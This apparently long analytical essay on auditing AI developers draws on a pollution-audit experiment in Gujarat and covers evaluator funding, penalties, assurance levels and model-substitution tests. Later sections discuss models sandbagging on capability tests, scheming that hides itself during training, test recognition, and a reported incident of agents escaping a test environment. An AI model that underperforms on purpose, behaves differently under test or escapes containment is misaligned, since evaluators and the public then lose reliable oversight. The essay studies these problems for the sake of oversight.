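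The system had several formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

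#### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a new system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audit years and left the others under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept the choice. Auditors were paid from a central pool instead of by the plant. In the first year, every auditor received 45,000 rupees per audit regardless of what they reported, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

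Technical staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the probability of a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They compared each auditor's readings with the rechecks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

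#### What the auditors had been reporting

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might. The results for particles in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, were especially striking:

| Plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
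| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, if plants knew when the auditor was coming and ran their cleaning equipment for the day. But that should have produced many very clean readings, and for smoke particles the auditors reported fewer of those than the rechecks found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just below the limit than to measure and document a very low one. Some auditors apparently took no measurements and so reported clean plants as dirtier than they were.

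#### What happened under the new system

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. They still made some false reports. For smoke particles, 39% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did in the second. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors. For one common measure of water pollution, the difference was roughly 27 milligrams per litre, nearly as much as the legal limit of 30.

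The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems, and it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. The board issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's electricity cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. In terms of the game, more honest audits raised the chance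 of exposure for all the plants under the new system, but only some of them faced a large penalty.

The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had records of breaking the rules and other samples from them were also very high. I find this persuasive evidence of the effect's direction, but less so of its size.

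### Which of the changes worked?

The experiment can't answer this directly, because every plant under the new system received all the changes together. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

Of the new system's components, the accuracy bonus has the best evidence for an effect of its own. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, presumably because the plants were becoming cleaner, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in the second year. However, auditors were also reassigned that year, and the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus. Auditors had also reported more pollution under the new system from the start, before the bonus existed, so the bonus can't explain the whole effect.

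There is also tentative evidence that rechecks improve accuracy on their own. Under the old system, without a bonus, random assignment or central payment, audit firms became more accurate after an engineer had recently rechecked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. If auditors had only lacked money, the extra income should have improved a firm's work at every plant it audited, but it did not. Higher pay may still have helped by giving auditors more to lose if the board struck them off.

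Duflo and colleagues argue that the components reinforce one another. If plants can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when somebody rechecks a few readings. If nobody rechecks, an assigned auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a side payment from the plant. This economic argument is plausible, but the experiment did not establish it. The old rule limiting auditors to three years at a plant gives it some further support, since rotation had evidently not been enough to make the reports honest.

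The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if, for example, the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Who selects and pays AI evaluators?

AI companies mostly decide which outside assessors get access. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers give assessors non-public information, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure, because a company that dislikes a report can deny the evaluator access to its next model.

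Brundage and colleagues recommend standardizing contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and requiring disclosure of financial relationships. They recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

More than 100 people signed the open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which concerns outside assessors who work inside an AI company. They want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the company. They also want evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. These conditions would remove some of the worst incentives, but they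 still allow a company to choose its evaluator and pay a flat fee. An evaluator who hopes for another contract can therefore still benefit from being agreeable.

#### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a solution closer to the Gujarat system. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the proposal puts at about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

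Such a fund would stop a company from rewarding or punishing a particular assessor through its fees. But unless contributions were compulsory, companies could still threaten to stop contributing if the fund kept choosing assessors they disliked. The people running the fund might then prefer uncontroversial assessors even if no company asked them to. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial money, which would make this problem harder to avoid at first.

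The proposal also has no clear equivalent of the random rechecks. Brundage and colleagues come closer by recommending that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the auditors' own work. They also want a body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To recheck an audit, a second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the model. This would take little work for a test of refusals, but it would not work as well for an interview or a judgment about a company's safety culture, which no one can repeat under the same conditions.

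Random assignment would be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could take the same measurements. There are only a few leading AI companies, and some kinds of evaluation require rare expertise. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, so with frequent rotation, every audit could be done by people who are still learning them. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest that longer assignments may suit them better. A fund could choose an evaluator at random from a short list of qualified candidates and appoint it for several years, without letting the company cancel.

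#### Are donors a better source of money?

Some evaluators avoid company fees by relying on donations. Koivula and Tlaie consider this funding too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors can also have views of their own. An evaluator may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report if its donors are worried about AI, or after a reassuring one if they want faster development.

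Refusing fees removes one of an evaluator's reasons to please the company, but others remain. The evaluator could lose its access, without which it has little to publish, and its staff may hope for a job at the company or still own shares in a former employer. Koivula and Tlaie mention that people who come from AI companies often can't sell their shares until some time has passed.

No source of funding makes an evaluator neutral, as the objection says, but that doesn't make all sources equally bad. A company that wants a reassuring report can withhold the model and choose which documents the evaluator sees, while a donor who wants an alarming report usually can't do either. Where the biases point in different directions, it helps to have more than one evaluator examine the same claim, as the AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends. If a group funded by donors and a group funded by fees rerun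 the test and both get 71, a reader doesn't need to trust either group's motives very much.

### What are the penalties for false statements?

Penalties for lying about AI safety vary greatly in size and in what they cover.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has prohibited developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not misstate whether they are following their own published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The manager who altered the log could not use this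 exemption. A company whose engineer attached the wrong file could claim good faith, but might still be liable if publishing the score without opening the file was unreasonable.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet faced a penalty under it. The legislature originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill on the condition that amendments reduce the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to submit required reports.

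Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even through negligence, when the Commission has asked for it. Because this includes incomplete information, it covers omissions better than a ban on false statements alone, but only if the Commission asks the question. Lying to a private evaluator is not in itself grounds for a fine under this rule, because the lie was not told to the Commission.

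The inspection game gives a rough idea of how much these fines deter. If the chance of exposure is 10%, a fine deters only frauds that would gain less than a ninth of its amount:

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About $110,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | About $110,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | About $330,000 |
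| EU AI Act, provider with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | About €33 million |

Releasing a major model a month early could easily be worth more than the American amounts. But a false report may include several violations, and a company caught lying could also lose customers or face lawsuits from investors, so its total loss could be much larger than the fine. However, courts and regulators may impose less than the maximum. The person who lies also may not be the one fined. If the manager would earn a bonus for the 98 and the company would pay the fine, the manager might lose only their job.

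Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% would deter as much as making the fine nine times larger. SB 53 may raise that chance a little, because it protects some employees who report dangers.

Illinois' SB 315 requires an audit, which can directly affect the chance of exposure. In the game, a compulsory audit means that the auditor always checks, but it doesn't improve the check. An audit that exposes 10% of frauds would still not deter the manager in the first example. The law also required the factories in Gujarat to have an audit, and they could face closure if they ignored it. Most submitted a report each year, but until someone other than the factories chose the auditors and rechecked their readings, the regulator had good reason to ignore the reports.

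## What can a short outside test of an AI developer establish?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks with a new model. The evaluation organisation Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators often have only black-box access, so they can send the model requests and read its answers, but can't inspect its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its internal computations.

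A short black-box test can prove that a model is dangerous, but it provides much weaker evidence that a model is safe and little evidence about whether the company is honest.

### What is the company claiming?

An AI company that invites an auditor makes several claims, some of them unspoken. Each can be false by mistake or on purpose. In the examples below, the auditor would see the same thing either way.

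| Claim | Honest error | Deliberate misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| You are testing the model we will release | An engineer connects the auditor to last week's version | A manager connects the auditor to a more cautious version |
| We ran these tests | One test crashed halfway and nobody noticed | Staff stopped one test when it was going badly and recorded it as complete |
| The tests showed this | A bug in the grading program counts partial answers as refusals | A manager picked the grading rule after seeing which one gave the best score |
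| These safeguards are active | An update switched a filter off for some customers | Managers switched it off because customers complained, and left it in the description |
| We have no other models like this | Whoever wrote the list had not heard of a research team's model | Whoever wrote the list left that model out |
| These are all the incidents | Support staff filed a serious incident as an ordinary complaint | A manager told them to file it that way |

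A short test can check some of a developer's claims, for instance by rerunning one of the developer's own tests. But the auditor learns only how one version of the model behaved on one connection. The developer may release a different version, and a filter that works for the auditor may be off for other users.

The last two claims are about completeness, and testing one model can't confirm them, however long the test lasts. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI companies rarely have just one model. They keep intermediate versions from training, research models for internal use, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can be right about the best-known model while the company runs a riskier one that nobody told the auditor about.

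Auditors may also be too forgiving when they discover an omission. Hamilton (2020), in *Error or Fraud?*, found that auditors were less sceptical when managers had left out a transaction than when they had recorded it wrongly, and less sceptical when managers had omitted information from a supporting document than when they had misrepresented it. Yet managers were likely to choose omission as a way to commit fraud. An evaluator who finds an undeclared model should therefore ask who knew about it and who wrote the list, just as they would after finding an altered log.

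### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), meant to indicate how strong a conclusion an audit of an AI company can support. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
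| Access | Requests to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of computer use; staff interviews | Full access to all models; any system, process or decision | Logs that reveal tampering; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
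| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Possible now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |
| Said to detect | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice where the auditor looked; cherry-picked results | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
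| Said to miss | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undeclared models; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Collusion between several parties; deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest.

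An AAL-1 audit is therefore a low-cost check in the sense used here, even though it costs $300,000. Most of the money pays for experts to test the model, and their skill doesn't help much against a company that gives them the wrong model.

*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Miles Brundage, the proposal's lead author, has founded a non-profit, AVERI, to advocate such audits. Despite his advocacy, the proposal openly describes what the cheaper levels would miss.

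#### Where does the distinction between error and fraud come from?

According to the proposal, audits at the two lower levels "may be able to detect errors" but are "less likely to be able to detect fraud". Its only reference for this claim is Hamilton (2016), *Evaluating the Intentionality of Identified Misstatements*, which studies a different question.

Hamilton gave audit managers and senior managers a misstatement that an audit had already found and asked how likely it was to be intentional. There were 82 participants, according to Hamilton's 2013 dissertation. Those who considered the perspective of the manager responsible for the misstatement judged it more likely to be intentional when the circumstances suggested a high risk of fraud than when they suggested a low one. The other participants gave about the same answer in both situations.

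This is useful to an AI evaluator who has just found a false score, because it takes little effort to ask what the manager knew and wanted at the time. But the experiment gave every participant a misstatement at the start, so it can't show how often a cheap audit would find one, or whether an expensive audit would find more.

The sentence is still probably right. Auditing standards make the same claim about financial audits, and the arithmetic of sampling and forged documents also supports it. But the table's entries for what each level detects and misses are informed judgments, not measured rates. To measure the rates, researchers would have to plant known misstatements in several audits at each level and count how many the auditors found. Until someone does this, nobody can express "high assurance" as a percentage.

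The boundary between the levels is also imprecise. Cherry-picking is listed among the problems AAL-2 can detect, and it can be deliberate. An auditor who samples the testing logs could well find the runs that the company left out. AAL-2 should therefore catch some fraud, if the company carelessly left the evidence in the logs.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

A favourable result means little if the company then releases a different model. In the dispute over Llama 4, for example, the version that did well on the leaderboard was not the one people could download.

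The two versions often differ for good reasons. Evaluators need a version without filters to find out what a model can do, because filters can hide a dangerous capability, but they need the filters on to test whether they work. Companies also keep changing a product after release by rewriting its standing instructions, giving it new tools or replacing one filter with another. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and it can make a test result out of date even if no one lied.

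At AAL-2, auditors are supposed to confirm that the audited model is the one in use by comparing statistical signatures of the two. Researchers have developed such comparisons mainly for customers who buy access to a model from a company that didn't build it. Many companies sell such access, and they can save money by secretly serving a cheaper model. The customer has to work out which model is being served from its text alone.

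Asking the model about itself does not help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers to technical questions, such as how large they are, less than 5% of the time.

#### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test, several times each, and counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. The test statistic is:

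average matches within the trusted sample + average matches within the service's sample − 2 × average matches between the samples

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 10 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the trusted copy and an answer from the service also match in 10 positions on average, the statistic is 10 + 10 − 20, or 0, and the two models look the same. If they match in only 7, the statistic is 10 + 10 − 14, or 6. The tester then calculates how often a difference that large would arise by chance.

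Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, its median chance of detecting an altered model was 77.4%. The alterations included storing the model's weights less precisely, which saves money, and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test also detected further training more than half the time, even when that training used only 1,000 examples. This matters for safety audits because a little extra training could change how often a model refuses requests.

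The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The tests cost less than $1 each and flagged 11 services. If all 31 had offered faithful copies, there would probably have been only one or two false alarms, so most of the 11 probably differed from the model Meta had released. But the test can't show whether a service changed the model on purpose to cut costs or, for example, its engineers implemented a setting incorrectly.

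Later work found such tests less reliable. When Cai and colleagues applied the same kind of test to less precise copies of smaller models, it detected the copies less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to tell an original model's text from a less precise copy's, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They conclude that text alone is a poor basis for detecting subtle changes, or changes by a provider that adapts to the test. Services that also report the probabilities of the words they produce give the tester stronger evidence, but many don't report them.

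#### Allowing for honest differences

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports a test with higher statistical power than earlier methods when only some of the answers come from another model. However, an honest service can also produce unusual text because of its settings, for example if it adds its own standing instructions or makes the model's word choice more random. A test that allows for all such settings needs a higher threshold for raising an alarm, so it detects fewer substitutions.

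*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to solve this by scoring each answer separately. It runs the claimed model locally to see how surprising each token of the answer is, and computes:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the total

An honest service's settings tend to shift all the scores in a batch together, so the method first adjusts for any such shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

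The company tried this on 26 apparently honest services for two models, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any of them. The honest settings it had to allow for included a repetition penalty that one model's developer uses itself. Without that allowance, the test would have flagged the developer's own service.

The table gives the chance of detection for one of the two models, Qwen3.8-27B, when another model writes some of the answers and the tester sends 200 requests. The short answers used fixed settings, and the longer ones used each provider's defaults.

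| Model that wrote the other answers | Short answers, 10% replaced | Short answers, 25% replaced | Longer answers, 10% replaced | Longer answers, 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen release, from an outside provider | 33% | 73% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen release, from its developer | 42% | 78% | 0% | 7% |

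The test is very good at detecting a model from another developer, but much less dependable at detecting the previous release of the same model. The bottom two rows show the same substitute from different providers. With longer answers, the test detects one fairly easily and the other almost never. In the harder case, when 10% of the answers came from the substitute, doubling the number of requests to 400 left the chance of detection at 0%.

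In TokenRhythm's comparison on short answers, its versions of the 2024 and 2025 tests detected none of the cases in which 10% of the answers came from the previous release. The company adapted both tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, so the tests might do better in an independent comparison.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a different test, for services that pass customers' requests on to someone else's model. The tester puts questions with only a few possible answers to both the service and a trusted source, and compares how often each answer comes back. The tester then combines the results across questions, allowing for the possibility that only some will reveal a difference.

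#### What this means for a safety audit

Most of these tests assume that the tester has a trusted copy of the model. The *API-TAIL* method needs the weights themselves, which a company that keeps its model secret won't hand over for a short test. The 2024 method can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, so an evaluator could save a few hundred answers during the safety test and compare them with answers from the public product after release.

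A match between the tested version and the public one would be moderately reassuring, but a difference would be hard to interpret, because the company may have changed the product's instructions for a harmless reason. The evaluator should therefore ask the company beforehand to list the differences between the two versions. The evaluator can then check the list, and any difference missing from it needs an explanation.

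Repeating part of the safety test on the public product is often more useful than comparing text. A text comparison shows whether two models differ, but the person relying on the audit wants to know whether they handle dangerous requests differently. If the model refused 98 of 100 requests in the audit and the product refuses 71 of 100 similar requests, something important has changed. A fall from 98 to 95 could easily be due to chance, and the evaluator would need several hundred more requests to find out.

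### Can a company answer the auditor differently?

An AI company could in principle give the auditor better answers than it gives ordinary users, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly on test rollers. Researchers have studied what an auditor can still conclude if the company can do this.

*XAudit*, a theoretical paper from 2022, sets out a formal definition from earlier work. Take all the models that would have given exactly the answers the auditor received. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if, for every one of those models, the true value of whatever the auditor wants to know is within ε of the auditor's estimate:

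|true value − estimate| ≤ ε

Suppose there are 10,000 possible dangerous requests. The auditor tries 100, and the model refuses them all. If the model could treat the other 9,900 in any way, its refusal rate could be anything from 1% to 100%. The best estimate would be the midpoint, 50.5%, and ε would be 49.5 percentage points. In an ordinary statistical analysis, 100 refusals out of 100 would be strong evidence of a refusal rate above 95%. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the model treats the auditor's requests like any others.

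A short test can establish more when the model is simple. If an auditor knows that a bank approves every applicant above a certain credit score, the auditor can find the threshold with a few well-chosen applications, and the bank can't cheat without giving answers that contradict the rule. *XAudit* shows that when the owner of a simple model must also explain the model's decisions, the auditor can sometimes narrow the possibilities to a single model.

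Large models are flexible enough for their operators to game a black-box audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) derives conditions under which no efficient manipulation-proof audit exists, and concludes that the operator of a large enough model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy. The experiments used models that classify rows of data, not chatbots. Modern chatbots are far more flexible, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller for them.

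An auditor can make manipulation harder by concealing which requests belong to the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this for an audit of whether a system treats two groups equally. Suppose the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points, and the audit includes 100 people from the smaller group. If the company can identify these people, it can hide the gap by changing as few as 20 answers. If the auditor conceals them among 10,000 others from the same group, the company has to change about 2,000 answers, which the auditor is more likely to notice.

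The simplest way to test a chatbot without the company noticing is to buy access as an ordinary customer and send requests that resemble everyone else's. This works only after release, because before then the company knows that every request comes from a tester. A pre-release test therefore depends more on the company's honesty than a later test of the public product, but only the pre-release test could stop a dangerous release.

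These results describe what a company could do. They are not evidence that any AI developer has done it, but they matter because a black-box test can't rule it out.

### When the model misleads the company too

A model's own behaviour, like that of people at the company, can make a test misleading. For instance, a model may do worse on a test of hacking skill than it would in real use, in a way that serves some goal it acquired in training. Evaluators call this sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues expect it to become more likely as models become more capable.

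Suppose a company reports that its model solved 12% of a set of hacking problems, and the auditor reruns the test and also gets 12%. After release, users find that the model can solve 60% of similar problems. The company's claim that the model was a poor hacker was false, but auditors would call it an error because everyone who made the claim believed it and nobody intended to mislead. The error may not have been careless if the test was as good as any available.

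The auditor's usual defences don't work here. Staff will answer interview questions sincerely, and the logs will be genuine. Rerunning the test is a good way to catch a manager who has altered the results, but here it will produce 12% again. The rerun is independent of the company, but it still depends on the model, so any number of evaluators who use the same test could be wrong together.

Deception by a company and deception by a model can look identical from outside, because in both cases the model behaves better in the test than in use. To tell them apart, the auditor has to find out what people at the company knew. If engineers had noticed that the model did worse on problems that looked like tests, and managers left this out of the report, the company misled the auditor by omission. If somebody trained the model to behave differently for evaluators, the company is responsible for the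 fraud, just as Volkswagen was responsible for its software.

The distinction also affects what the auditor should distrust. After a fraud, the auditor has to distrust everything else that came from the same people. After sandbagging, the auditor should distrust other tests of the same model, including those the company ran in good faith. The staff may then be the auditor's best allies, since they have as much reason as anyone to want to know what their model can do.

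If black-box access includes the model's written reasoning, that reasoning can help the evaluator distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a genuine limit on what the model can do, according to Charnock and colleagues. If the model works out the right answer in its reasoning and then gives a wrong one, the score clearly doesn't measure its ability. But finding no such passage proves little, because the written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines the answer.

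### What short tests do well

A short test is most useful when it finds something. If evaluators get a model to write a working program for breaking into computers, the company's claim that the model can't do so is false, regardless of who chose the documents or how honest the managers are. Evaluators could miss this ability if the company substituted a more cautious model or if the model sandbagged, but once they have found it, the finding is wrong only if they made a mistake themselves, such as misjudging whether the program worked.

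According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes that test models before release have found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. Charnock and colleagues write that black-box tests can reveal dangerous capabilities and ways around a model's safeguards.

Short tests are also good at catching careless mistakes. If an engineer has connected the auditor to the wrong version or an update has switched off a filter, the results will often look odd within an hour, and the company will want to help find out why. The chance of noticing a faulty safeguard depends on how often it fails:

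| Share of dangerous requests on which the safeguard fails | Chance that 300 random requests reveal a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% |

The evaluator would need to send about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of catching the rarest of these failures. A computer can do that in an afternoon if the company allows it. But these figures describe average users. Someone who wants to misuse a model will rephrase a request until it works, so skilled evaluators should spend part of their time doing the same.

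A short test also carries less risk for the company. Evaluators with deeper access might leak trade secrets, or carry what they learn to a competitor they also evaluate. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. A version of the model without safeguards would be dangerous if someone stole it or an evaluator misused it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms, but setting them up takes staff time. A company that would refuse a six-month audit may accept a one-week test, and can repeat it with every release.

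Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with little extra information might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, or for a new model that poses little risk to society. That seems reasonable for an update if somebody has already examined the original model in depth. The suggestion is harder to apply to a new model, because the judgment that the model poses little risk may itself come from the company or from a short test.

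The main objection to short tests is that a company may present a favourable result as proof of safety. Evaluators can make this harder by controlling how their conclusion is worded. In the sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1, the evaluators report that they tested the model for three weeks, using only requests to it, and within those limits found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. Evaluators would do better still to add who chose the version they tested and whether anyone has compared it with the version on sale.

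## What does deeper access to an AI developer reveal?

A short outside test shows how a model behaves, but many of a developer's claims are about what its staff did, such as which tests they ran, how they trained the model, and whether they told whoever approved the release about any problems. To check these claims, an evaluator needs to see what an employee can see. This access makes careless and selective reporting much easier to find and fraud harder to carry out. However, under the arrangements that developers have made public so far, they still make the final decision about much of what an evaluator sees.

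### What each kind of access can expose

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence inside a developer into infrastructure, staff and documents. They expect most assessments to need all three, so that evaluators can check one source against another. The table divides the evidence into narrower categories and includes hypothetical claims.

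| Access | A false claim it could expose | Who could still withhold or alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model internals | "The model can't do this", when it can but holds back in tests | Whoever loads the model could load a different one |
| Intermediate versions | "This behaviour never appeared during training" | The training team, which decides which versions to keep |
| Raw test logs | "It refused 98 of 100 requests" | Anyone with permission to edit or delete logs |
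| Training records | "We did not train it on the test questions" | Engineers who leave a dataset off the list |
| Decision records | "The safety team approved the release" | Managers who write the minutes, or who settle the matter by phone |
| Internal messages | "Nobody knew about the problem" | Staff who delete messages or use private phones |
| Staff interviews | "We follow this procedure every time" | Managers who choose or coach the interviewees, and employees who fear for their jobs |

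Logs, training records and the model itself mostly show what happened. Decision records, messages and interviews are better for finding out who knew about it, so they matter more for telling fraud from error. An auditor could have used training records to test Meta's denial that it trained Llama 4 on test questions. Internal messages might show whether anyone at Meta expected readers to confuse the version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked on LMArena with the one it released.

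Testing intermediate versions of a model can reveal things that testing only the final version would miss. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear from view, perhaps because the model has learned to describe its reasoning in innocent terms. Charnock and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later on. An evaluator who saw only the final version would not know about this trend, and the company might not either if nobody there had looked for it.

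Model internals are a promising source of evidence. An evaluator with access to them can retrain the model to bring out abilities it may be hiding, or look for internal signals that it recognises a test. But nobody can yet read a model's weights as an accountant reads a ledger, so failing to find hidden abilities or signs of test recognition is only weak evidence that they are absent.

Logs are more useful if the evaluator can search the system that holds them instead of receiving exported files. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators from METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading, and requested a fuller set of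 transcripts because the first had limitations. But according to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, so they had to rely on OpenAI to fill any gaps they noticed.

### Did this model pass all its release tests?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around specific safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. For example, an AI company might claim that its new model passed all 12 release tests.

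The evaluator takes the list of tests from the release policy as it stood before testing began, in case somebody later dropped one. The evaluator takes the list of runs from the system that schedules jobs on the company's computers, because the results folder may be incomplete. The scheduler shows 15 runs. Eleven tests ran once each and passed. The refusal test has a pass mark of 95 out of 100. It ran four times, with scores of 71, 73, 70 and 96, and the report gives only the 96.

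If the model really refused about 71% of such requests, the chance of scoring 96 or more would be less than one in a billion, so something must have changed before the fourth run.

#### Which version took which test?

The evaluator next looks at the version identifiers. A company can identify a model by a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. In the logs, the first 14 runs have one hash and the last has another. After the third failure, the team had trained the model further to make it refuse more, and the company released this new version.

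No version passed all 12 tests. The old version passed 11 and failed the refusal test. The new version passed the refusal test, but nobody ran it on the other 11. The extra training could easily have changed its results on those, yet every score in the report is correct. A short outside test would probably have missed this, because an evaluator who reran the refusal test on the released model would have got a score of about 96.

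The evaluator should calculate the hash directly from the model in use and compare it with the one in the logs, because somebody with the right permissions could have typed the logged hash in by hand.

#### Who knew?

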